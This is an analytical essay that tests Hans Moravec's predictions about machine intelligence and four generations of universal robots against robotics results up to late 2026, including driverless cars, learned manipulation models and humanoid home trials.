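Moravec was right about physical skill, where machines still lag behind their performance in chess, mathematics and conversation. This is an important success, because many people would have guessed that a machine able to prove great theorems could also clear a table. His forecast for the abilities he expected machines to master last runs to 2048, so it can't be judged yet.

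### One water level and fixed heights

Some tasks get much more computing power than others, but Moravec's metaphor puts the water at the same height everywhere. He reasoned that a computer is universal, so it can run a program for any task. Yet by his own figures, Deep Blue was worth 3 million MIPS at chess and only 1,000 MIPS at anything else, a 3,000-fold difference. He also knew that people working in oil exploration and intelligence gathering had regular access to the largest computers.

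Better programming can also reduce the computing power a task requires. The power needed for the same strength at chess fell from 3 million MIPS to 68, a factor of about 44,000, or more than 15 doublings. Hardware that doubled in power every year would take about 15 years to provide the same gain. A forecast that considers only hardware will therefore be too late wherever programmers find a better method.

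A single skill also covers a range of heights on the map. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that computers took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to better than any person. The height also depends on the rules. Hsu recounts that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977 in a blitz game, with five minutes a side, but needed another 11 years to do it in a regulation game. Theorem proving covers an even wider range, from the Robbins conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis, so putting it on the map as one foothill hid three decades of progress.

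Computing power works best as a measure of a skill's difficulty for machines within a single field. Araujo (2021) found that it explains between 38 and 94 percent of the improvement in computer chess and Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) extends this analysis to weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and finds that growing investment in computing produced better results there too. These studies support Moravec's belief that computing power matters, but they don't compare the difficulty of different skills, which is necessary to forecast the order in which machines will overtake people. Duch had raised this problem in the 1998 exchange, arguing that the right structure for a program is fairly simple in chess, much more complex in the board game Go, and more complex still in everyday thinking.

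The physicist Max Tegmark made the landscape famous again in his book *Life 3.0*. He wrote that he loved the metaphor, and he drew a picture of it. *AI: The Great Flood*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, describes the picture. In Tegmark's version, the height of the land represents how difficult a task is for computers, and the sea level represents what computers can do.

This makes the picture true by definition, because a skill counts as under water whenever a computer can do it. The picture therefore can't be used to predict which skills computers will gain next unless someone measures the heights independently. Moravec's version is more useful, and could be proved wrong, because his evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect some skills to be higher than others before anyone has tested a machine on them.

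Tegmark also added a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI themselves. Until then people make the water rise, but afterward machines can do it, perhaps much faster. Moravec dated the flooding of the peaks by extending past growth in computing, so if the rise sped up in this way, the peaks would flood before his date.

### Training data and answers that are easy to check

Some critics doubt that there is a pattern to explain. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site normaltech.ai, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither group interesting. They talk about the tasks that are hard for only one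 side, and among those, whatever is hard for people is bound to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

Another critic makes a similar case in *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributing the paradox to our tendency to remember surprising examples, but does not think the idea should be thrown out. The objection is sound against the paradox as a general law, but weaker against Moravec's landscape, where he named particular skills and said which ones machines would master last.

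*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also offers a different explanation of why some tasks are easier for AI than others. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one. Nobody can give a program immediate and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments, so legal reasoning may stay hard for AI even though it is as recent in evolution as chess. Medical reasoning may be limited by the state of medical knowledge. On this view, computers do abstract reasoning well in closed worlds with fixed rules and badly elsewhere.

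The record in mathematics fits this explanation well. A Lean checker automatically accepts or rejects a proof of any length, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. The same essay calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth and describes scientific research as still unsolved. The results of 2026 have made that judgment out of date for mathematics, but mathematics is also the science in which answers are easiest to check.

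Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) defends a revised version of the evolutionary account. Erdil argues that for a skill to be hard to automate, it must be old and natural selection must have rewarded small improvements in it for a long time. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage if the rest of the species is bad at it, and language is recent. This would explain why fluent chatbots came before capable household robots. Moravec could have reached the same conclusion if he had separated language from the rest of social interaction.

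Erdil also corrects Moravec's claim in *Mind Children* that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. The human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, while Erdil puts the information in the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have stored finished skills in that detail, and must mostly have shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns. Moravec made much the same point about the genome in the 1998 paper.

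The other factor in Erdil's account is data. He expects AI to master a skill earlier if it can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. In December 2024 he predicted that the next tasks AI would master would include software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, and that the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer. The mathematical results came less than two years later, so they support his account better than if he had devised it afterward.

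The explanations based on evolution, data and ease of checking all predict that robots will be late to match people's skill with their hands. Natural selection has worked on movement for a very long time, the internet contains little record of the forces in people's fingers, and a robot has to try things out in the physical world. So we can't use the lag in physical skill to decide which explanation is right.

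Image recognition is a better test of whether evolutionary age or the supply of data explains the order. Vision is ancient and highly evolved, so the evolutionary explanation implies that machines should have mastered image recognition late. They mastered it early, which favors the data explanation, because photographs were plentiful and people could label them. Senior management would be a good test in the other direction, because it is a recent skill with little usable data and slow, ambiguous feedback. Erdil expected AI to take over substantial parts of it fairly early, but he also thought the shortage of data would be especially severe there.

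## The comparison with animal evolution and four generations of robots

Moravec also used evolution to work out how robots might reach the peaks of his landscape. He expected them to pass through stages resembling a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person, with the robots at each stage useful enough to sell. The comparison with animals goes back to his Stanford years, when he opened his 1978 essay with a section on the natural history of intelligence.

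### Building minds from the bottom up

In his 1991 essay, Moravec compared three ways to build a thinking machine. Researchers could copy a nervous system in detail, but examining a working brain is slow and tedious. They could program reasoning directly, but he thought this had solved only about a millionth of the problem. Or they could start with machines that see and move, and add abilities a few at a time. He preferred the third way because natural intelligence had evolved like this. He later wrote for Edge that, as far as anyone knows, no human-level intelligence has ever developed in either of the other ways.

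Moravec's argument depends on intelligence having evolved in small steps. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so every change on the path to human intelligence left a working animal. Moravec inferred that engineers could follow a similar path without a great theory. Where insight failed, they could use trial and error, and the market would take the place of natural selection by keeping the robots that sold. He made this case to Duch in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others, and added that engineers can take a shortcut by occasionally looking at how animals solved a problem.

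Animals evolved along such a path, but that doesn't prove that products can follow one. A lizard only has to feed itself and breed, while a robot has to do a job more cheaply than a person or a simpler machine. If one stage loses money, companies may never pay for the next. Moravec himself wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work in 1999, and that the companies that had made them were struggling or defunct.

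### Where the factor of ten million comes from

Moravec believed that technology was retracing the growth of nervous systems about ten million times as fast as evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he reached this figure by matching the number of neurons in large brains to the number of bits in computer memories.

| Animals | Neurons | Million years ago | Year computers had about as many bits |
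|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 570 | 1940 |
| First vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 | 1965 |
| Small mammals | Several hundred million | 220 | 1985 |
| Small primates | Several billion | Just under 65 | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 | 2000 |
| People | 100 billion | 0 | 2005 (forecast) |

From the first row to the last, 570 million years of evolution correspond to 65 years of computing, a ratio of just under nine million. In the Edge essay, Moravec instead used the weight of nervous systems. The largest ones doubled in mass about every 15 million years, so computers that double in power every 18 months are growing ten million times as fast.

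Both calculations compare only sizes. Computer memories grow because chips get cheaper, so the factor of ten million largely reflects falling chip prices. We can't use it to work out how long engineers need to turn a bigger computer into a more capable robot. Size is also a poor guide to intelligence in animals, since elephants have larger brains than humans.

The table cannot be used to predict when human-level machines will arrive either. Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. Taken literally, the match would mean that computers equal the human brain in 2005. Memory in his list grew tenfold about every eight years, so if a neuron is equivalent to 1,000 bits, the date moves to about 2030.

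In *robotics*, an article for the Encyclopædia Britannica, Moravec (2003) compared the behavior of robots with that of animals. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as advanced as a guppy's came perhaps 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, he wrote, so at that rate they could match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years.

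This is better evidence than memory chips, but the result depends on which robot we match to which animal. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec had matched them as follows:

- Light-seeking "tortoises" of about 1950, with two vacuum tubes each, to bacteria.
- The Johns Hopkins "Beast" of the early 1960s, which found wall outlets and recharged itself, to a single-celled paramecium.
- The line-following Stanford Cart and SRI's robot Shakey, both from about 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems.
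- The obstacle-avoiding Cart of 1980 to a slug.
- Robots that mapped corridors in the early 1990s to the tiniest fish or middling insects.
- His own three-dimensional mapping program of 2000 to a guppy.

On this list, robots took 30 years to get from the first nervous systems to the guppy. At that pace, they would need more than 50 more years to reach human level, arriving there in the 2050s instead of the late 2030s. Moravec may have left out the robots of 1970 because mainframes controlled them by radio, but the choice of starting point moves the date by more than 15 years. Matching his program to a guppy is also generous, because the program mapped rooms, while a guppy also finds food, escapes predators and breeds.

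### At most 10¹⁸ survival experiments

In the 1998 exchange, Moravec estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. He concluded that engineers could do the same with a feasible amount of trial and error, especially since they had already made much of the necessary progress.

He did not show how he got the number. A survival experiment is presumably the life of one animal. Spread over 550 million years, 10¹⁸ lives come to about 1.8 billion a year, far fewer than the number of animals on Earth, so he must have counted only our ancestors and perhaps their close relatives. But those animals lived among predators, prey and rivals that were evolving too, and engineers would have to find another way to test their robots as thoroughly.

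A finite search can still require too many trials to be practical. If engineers worked at ten million times the speed of evolution, they would have 55 years for the whole job. Moravec credited progress in computing to hundreds of thousands of workers. If 300,000 people had to carry out 10¹⁸ trials in 55 years, each would have to complete about 2,000 every second.

Simulation would not solve the problem. If each trial ran a lizard-sized program, at 5,000 MIPS, for the equivalent of one year, all the trials together would take about 1.6 × 10³⁵ instructions. A computer that executes 10¹⁸ instructions a second would need five billion years to run them.

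Engineers therefore have to succeed with far fewer trials than evolution had. Moravec had good reasons to think they could, since people can plan ahead, take bigger steps and copy animals. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he estimated that human intelligence took about a billion small evolutionary steps, which would mean that up to a billion lives went into each one. For 300,000 engineers to make a billion improvements in 55 years, each would have to make about 60 a year.

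That sounds possible for a large industry, but only if engineers need few failures for each success. Moravec had no estimate of that number. Hanson had pointed out this gap in 1998, when he asked how many trials the work would take and what each would cost.

### From scripts to reasoning

Moravec planned four generations of what he called universal robots, mass-produced mobile machines that could be programmed to do almost any simple physical chore. He estimated the computing power each generation would need from the size of a comparable animal's brain, using the rate he had derived from the retina, about 50,000 MIPS a gram. An error in that rate would change all four estimates by the same factor, so the ratios between them would stay the same.

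| Generation | Animal | MIPS in 1999 | MIPS in 2008 | How the robot chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 20,000 | Follows a fixed program |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 100,000 | Weighs alternatives by past reward and punishment |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 5 million | Rehearses in a simulated world |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 100 million | Reasons about the simulated world |

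In 1991 Moravec explained the differences using the example of a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff in its owner's kitchen and bangs its elbow while chopping the meat.

Moravec's first-generation robot follows a script, doing step A, then B, then C. If it bangs its elbow, it keeps doing so until the owner finds it another place to work or persuades the software company to fix the program. Moravec compared its brainpower to a reptile's and said it had "the personality of a washing machine". He still expected it to find and handle most objects, climb stairs, clean bathrooms and weed lawns, using a separate complex program for each task.

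A second-generation program offers alternatives at every step. For example, the robot can chop with its right hand or its left, and each choice has a weight, a number that measures how desirable it is. Separate routines detect problems such as collisions and lower the weights of the choices the robot has just made. Others raise the weights when a job goes well or the batteries are full. Suppose the right hand starts at 1.0 and the left at 0.8, and each collision cuts the weight of the hand in use by a tenth. After three collisions the right hand's weight is 0.73, and the robot switches to its left. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" or "bad".

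A third-generation robot rehearses in a simulation first, so it doesn't have to make its mistakes in the real kitchen as the second generation does. When its simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the program adjusts the weights as if the collision had really happened. After many rehearsals, the robot cooks the meal correctly on its first real attempt. It can also replay a finished job and try variations.

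The simulation has to include much that the robot's cameras cannot see, such as what a cupboard probably contains and how hard to turn a faucet. In later versions, Moravec added what things are called, where they belong, what they are for, and what people believe and want. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could consult its model of the household and answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners. He expected that building the simulators would require thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience.

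The fourth generation adds a reasoning program. Such programs need small amounts of clean information, but a camera supplies huge amounts of noisy data. The simulation provides the information they need because it already holds clean facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. It can also save the reasoning program from wasted effort, an idea Moravec modeled on Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program, which checked a statement against a diagram before trying to prove it.

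Moravec did not extend the elbow example to this last stage. Judging by the design, the robot could work out that any job that needs a wide swing of the arm will cause trouble at that counter, and roll out the pastry on the table instead.

The animals in this scheme stand for amounts of computing power more than for ways of thinking. Real lizards can learn from reward and punishment, and so can bees, whose brains are far smaller than a mouse's.

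### How the dates and requirements changed

In 1991 Moravec gave each generation a decade, with the first arriving between 2000 and 2010 and the last between 2030 and 2040. In 1997 he told the television series NOVA that the first was due "around 2010 now". His slides for an October 2000 talk, *Robots*, give the date as 2020. Two months later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he gave 2010 again.

| Version | Lizard | Mouse | Monkey | Human |
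|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | 2010 | Not given | Not given | 2040 |
| Moravec, October 2000 | 2020 | By 2030 | Not given | By about 2050 |
| *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, December 2000 | 2010 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Moravec, 2003 | Around 2020 | By about 2030 | By 2040 | Before 2050 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 2008 | 2010 | Not given | Not given | 2040 |

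The 2010 date in the 2008 article was probably left over from 1999. By 2008 Moravec had given the date as 2020 at least twice, and he had just raised the computing requirement fourfold, which would suggest a later date rather than an earlier one. The 2003 encyclopedia article is a better record of his later view. In *Hans Moravec*, an interview with the writer Roy Christopher, he likewise expected a first generation and the beginnings of a second by 2018. *Robots*, a later version of the slides, adds a froglike utility robot in 2015 but gives it about the same computing power as the lizardlike robot of 2020.

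The decade Moravec gave each stage does not come from the fossil record or from the growth of computing power. By his dates, small primates appeared about 155 million years after small mammals, and people about 65 million years after that. At ten million times the speed, the first step would take about 15 years and the second six or seven. He told Robot Books that a decade was probably too long for the later steps, because each had taken evolution about half as long as the one before. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS takes a little over 14 doublings, or about 14 years at one doubling a year. He allowed 30 years for the four generations, which left time for slower hardware or for writing the software.

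Moravec also changed which animals he matched to a given computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec (1998) compared the spatial sense of a 1,000-MIPS vacuum cleaner to that of a very small lizard. A year later, he equated 1,000 MIPS with the mental power of a guppy. By 2008 he put the guppy at 10,000 MIPS and its brain at 0.1 grams, the weight he had given in 1999 for a goldfish's brain.

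The guppy's figure rose tenfold because Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power a robot needs to find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings, not because he learned anything new about guppies. Both estimates matched the computers then on sale. High-end desktops had just reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, and home computers offered about 10,000 in 2008. If a lack of computing power had been the only obstacle, reliable robots should have followed soon after 1999, but they did not.

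### Six months without a serious fault

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec drew three customer requirements from the failure of earlier robot companies. A robot vehicle has to be reasonably priced, customers must be able to put it to work or change its routine without calling in specialists, and it must run for at least six months before it needs reprogramming or other changes.

Engineers make robots more reliable by fixing the most frequent fault, which exposes a rarer one, and then fixing that. By 1999 this had produced robots that ran for years without a fault, but only on prearranged routes. The best robots that planned their own routes lasted for days. A robot that got lost every three days would have to become 60 times as reliable to last six months.

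Moravec did not specify how many robots must run for six months without a fault, which greatly affects how reliable each one has to be. If faults occur at random and at a steady rate, only 37 percent of robots that average six months between faults will get through six months without one. For 90 percent to manage it, the average has to be nearly five years. One robot with a clean record is therefore weak evidence, and a fair trial needs many robots in many customers' buildings.

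This standard is stricter than natural selection. Moravec noted that insects routinely take lethal risks. Their species survives as long as enough of them breed, but a customer will not accept a robot that falls down the stairs, even if most other robots of the same model still work.

### A test for each generation

Moravec described the generations in enough detail to check whether each has arrived. The tests below follow his descriptions, and all of them use the six-month standard.

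| Generation | What the robot has to do | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | Do many unrelated chores in ordinary buildings by running different programs, with no specialist to install it | A machine with one job, or a demonstration in a prepared room |
| Second (mouse) | Make fewer mistakes in its owner's home over time, and learn a new task from praise and blame | Improvements that the manufacturer sends out as updates |
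| Third (monkey) | Look over an unfamiliar kitchen, rehearse a new job in simulation, and do it properly at the first physical attempt | Training in a simulator at the factory that does not model the owner's kitchen |
| Fourth (human) | Draw a general lesson from one job and apply it to a different one, across the full range of human work | A reasoning program that needs a person to enter the facts and carry out its advice |

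The order of the generations is more plausible than their dates, because each builds on the one before. Rehearsal is useful only if the robot has weights to adjust, and the reasoning program needs facts from the simulation. But engineers can develop the parts separately, and Moravec expected the AI industry to perfect reasoning while roboticists were still working on sight and movement. So a robot might pass part of a later test before it is reliable enough to pass the first one.

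In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec also described how to test his claim that computing power will eventually bring human-level abilities. If he is right, robots should match one animal after another as computers get faster. He would be wrong if some animal or human skill remained out of reach even after robots had enough power to match the whole brain. Graphics processors now provide that much power by his estimate, so the test has become relevant. It is still hard to apply, because observers cannot distinguish a skill that computers can never have from one that nobody has yet programmed.

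## What robots could do by the end of 2026

No robot on sale in December 2026 can work for six months in an ordinary building, doing almost any simple chore, without a serious fault. Moravec first expected such a robot by 2010, and later by about 2020. Robots that only have to get from one place to another now do a great deal of paid work, but those that have to handle things do much less, except in warehouses and factories arranged to suit them.

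### The record in 2010

In 1999 Moravec listed vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage as chores for the person-sized robot he expected in 2010. By then, vacuuming was the only one of these chores that robots did in many homes, and those robots were far simpler than the one he had described. iRobot had sold 5 million Roombas, according to Discover's *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected* (2010), a discussion among four roboticists. In the 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec dismissed the Roomba as a crude machine that wandered at random, noticed only what was right next to it and could get stuck among furniture and toys. He wanted a vacuum cleaner that maps the home and works for months unattended. The Roomba sold well without a map because a robot that misses a patch of carpet will probably cross it on a later pass.

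Industrial robots also arrived later than Moravec forecast. He had projected large industrial markets for robots with three-dimensional vision by 2005, but Seegrid took until late 2007 to sell its first dozen tuggers.

Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot who had helped Moravec with the Cart at Stanford, told the Discover panel that robots still needed to recognize objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as well as a six-year-old, and understand other people as well as a child of eight or nine. Software has since largely reached the first two goals, but robots are still well short of the third.

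Brooks's example of a six-year-old's dexterity was tying shoelaces. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an Epoch AI survey of robot abilities, describes two robots that could thread laces. Google DeepMind's took about four times as long as a person, and ByteDance's took about five times as long as a person and succeeded 83 percent of the time. Neither company showed that its robot could lace a different kind of shoe.

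By one of Brooks's measures, robot navigation improved about as fast as computers did, much as Moravec expected. The measure is how far a robot can travel by itself in six hours. Brooks gave 20 meters for the Cart in 1979, 2,000 meters for a robot that led tours of a laboratory in 1992, and 200 kilometers for the cars in a desert race in 2005. That is a ten-thousandfold increase in 26 years, or a doubling about every two years. Ordinary computers went from about 1 MIPS to several thousand over the same period. The three robots had very different jobs, so the steady pace may be partly luck.

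### Robots that carry and clean

Moravec estimated that 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work in 1999. In 2025, companies sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics, nearly twelve times as many. The 2025 figure comes from a press release by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, which appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These robots made up almost half of the roughly 250,000 service robots sold for professional use. Households bought another 34.2 million robots, mostly for domestic chores. The federation surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale its results up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

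Moravec was therefore right about which robots would sell first, but he expected them too soon. In 1999 he thought that robots able to find their way reliably through unfamiliar buildings were less than a decade away. Many of today's machines still work only in places that someone has mapped for them. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, but Rivière and Denain point out that most have little autonomy. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots. These are even further from what Moravec had in mind, because most repeat fixed movements.

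The more autonomous machines include Aethon's T3, which carries supplies between hospital floors, and Amazon's Proteus, which moves loads of up to 400 kilograms around warehouses. Thousands of driverless trucks haul material in remote mines. Small wheeled robots and drones deliver food to paying customers, though only in limited zones, and the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck in the road. Rivière and Denain infer high reliability for most of these machines from customers' continued use, not from published fault rates.

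They also explain why navigation matured first. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, so what a robot learns in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's cars are the strongest evidence that machines can match people at getting around. They give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Navlab 5, by comparison, needed researchers on board to work the throttle and brake. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the distance is too long for chance to explain so large a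 gap.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept the cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

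The freeway incident shows a weakness in Moravec's six-month standard, which is applied to one robot at a time. Cars in a fleet share software, so a scene that causes an error in one car is likely to cause the same error in others. A thousand cars can each run for months without a fault and then all make that error in the same week.

A Waymo car is also a specialist. It has no hands, and it needs different software and a different body for any other chore.

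### Learned control of arms and hands

Moravec expected programmers to write a separate program for each chore. Most of the leading companies now train a single large neural network instead. In the most common design, a vision-language-action model, the network receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements for the robot's motors. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text. They train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people using remote control, and then fine-tune it on recordings of the particular task.

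The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with networks trained for a single task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs. Rivière and Denain report that the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

The company Physical Intelligence has published some of the best results. It trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and the model could then put clothes in a laundry basket and make beds in other homes, though often not on the first try. The company reports a 94 percent success rate in tests with unfamiliar objects.

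Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that shows the first signs of combining skills from different tasks to do something new, such as using an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. In one test, the model controlled a two-armed industrial robot, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding. The robot folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A person can also teach the model a task by talking it through the steps, and those sessions can then be used to train a second model to give the instructions.

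Such models have done worse in other researchers' tests. *HEIR* (2026) tested publicly downloadable models on household scenes, and without extra training they failed too badly for a useful comparison. The researchers then fine-tuned the models and gave three of them 20 pick-and-place tasks, with three tries at each. The best model succeeded 68 percent of the time and π0.5 only 37 percent. These results don't contradict Physical Intelligence's own, because the tasks differed, but they show that a success rate in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

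*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general robot models on tasks that need common sense about objects, again without extra training. No model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task. Success rates fell below 20 percent when the object was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside a container. Every model also failed the test of object permanence, which means knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The models could not use what their cameras had recorded earlier. Engineers are working on this fault, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

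### Moravec's list of chores

The table compares some chores Moravec gave the first-generation robot in *Rise of the Robots* with what robots could do in 2026.

| Chore | Best results by 2026 | Paid work or demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming, mowing lawns | Millions of single-purpose machines | Paid work |
| Delivering things | Food deliveries in limited zones; supplies in hospitals | Paid work |
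| Picking up clutter | Some success in unfamiliar homes | Demonstration |
| Cleaning surfaces | Wiping counters, some of it in unfamiliar homes | Mostly demonstration |
| Taking out the garbage | Parts of the job; no robot had taken a bag out of its bin or closed it | Mostly demonstration |

Different robots do the various paid jobs in the first two rows, and almost none of them has an arm. Moravec expected a universal robot to do all of these jobs.

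Cooking, which Moravec used to explain the four generations, is further off. At the start of 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of robots that could grill meat, make an omelet or put together a peanut butter sandwich. Zippy, a kitchen robot that professional chefs use, starts with ingredients that people have peeled and cut. No general-purpose robot had made a complete pasta dish, let alone beef Stroganoff.

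### A test in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, published the most demanding household test so far. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere, without any data from the test homes. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

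In Figure's trials, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to tidy a room, with no partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Staff checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for those tasks.

The result is good evidence that learned skills can transfer to new homes, but only for three tasks. The robots also fell far short of Moravec's standard of reliability. Suppose a household robot does one chore a day, and we want 90 percent of robots to get through six months without a failure. Each robot could then fail only about once in 1,700 chores. Figure's robots failed 44 percent of the time, about 750 times as often.

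That comparison is too harsh, because a badly made bed is a nuisance, not the kind of fault that made Moravec's customers return a robot. But even if only one failure in a hundred were serious, the failure rate would still have to fall more than sevenfold. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics has not been solved, as Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

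### Paid work with arms and hands

Robots handle objects commercially where the job is narrow and the surroundings are controlled. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows a wide range of warehouse goods, from books to bags of candy, at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99 percent reliable.

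Folding laundry is the clearest example of a learned skill that customers pay for. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. Towels are much alike, though. In the company's own tests, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95 percent of the time with T-shirts and shorts but only 75 percent of the time with harder items such as jeans.

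The launch of a robot is weak evidence that it will stay in use. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. Four months later, the company updated its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), to say that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

### Humanoid robots

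Humanoids look most like the machine Moravec predicted, and companies are building them quickly. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial use in 2025. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The two counts use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

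Few of these robots do the work of a person. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. Sellers (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments had quadrupled but that most of the robots were still in laboratories and showrooms.

One of the few detailed accounts of a humanoid robot in industry comes from BMW's factory in South Carolina. Salvador reports that during a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure's robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's wireless network. The pilot shows that a humanoid can keep doing a routine task for months, but conventional industrial robots have moved parts for decades.

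Most larger deployments are still only planned. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### Work done by remote operators

A robot that finishes a job may have had remote help from a person. According to LiveNews.co.nz, the federation warns that most humanoids in use are specialized and often need a human operator. The company 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. NEO has basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

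Loki Robotics' cleaning robots nominally come close to Moravec's six months. They worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than half a year, but needed remote operators for many unusual cases. One of Physical Intelligence's customers also has a remote intervention team, and found that the team was less tired with a newer model.

This help makes a robot useful sooner, because customers get finished work while the company collects recordings for training. But it hides how much the robot can do alone. A fair record would give the number of interventions per hour. DYNA reported none during a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 percent success rate.

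### Later mechanisms came first

Moravec expected robots to follow fixed programs first, then learn from reward and punishment, then rehearse in simulation, and finally reason. Robots now use parts of all four approaches, but none has met the standard for the first stage.

Moravec assigned learning from reward to his second, mouselike generation of robots. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that improves by reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to good results. This training raised the model's success rate and speed on real tasks. The company does the training itself, whereas Moravec's second-generation robot would adapt to its owner's kitchen. He also expected the heaviest learning to happen at the factory, so the training method fits his plan better than the order in which the abilities have arrived.

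Simulation belongs to Moravec's third generation of robots. SkildAI trains its models in huge numbers of simulations with robots of many shapes. 1X uses a network that has learned to generate video, and derives the robot's actions from the scenes the network predicts. This method is close to Moravec's idea of rehearsal. He thought thousands of programmers would be needed to write the simulators, but 1X's network learned from recordings.

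Language models supply some of the knowledge that Moravec wanted in later generations of robots. According to Rivière and Denain, these models can work out what a robot needs to do, decide where objects belong and keep track of a long plan. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. A robot may still have trouble picking up a fork, even when the model correctly identifies the drawer it belongs in.

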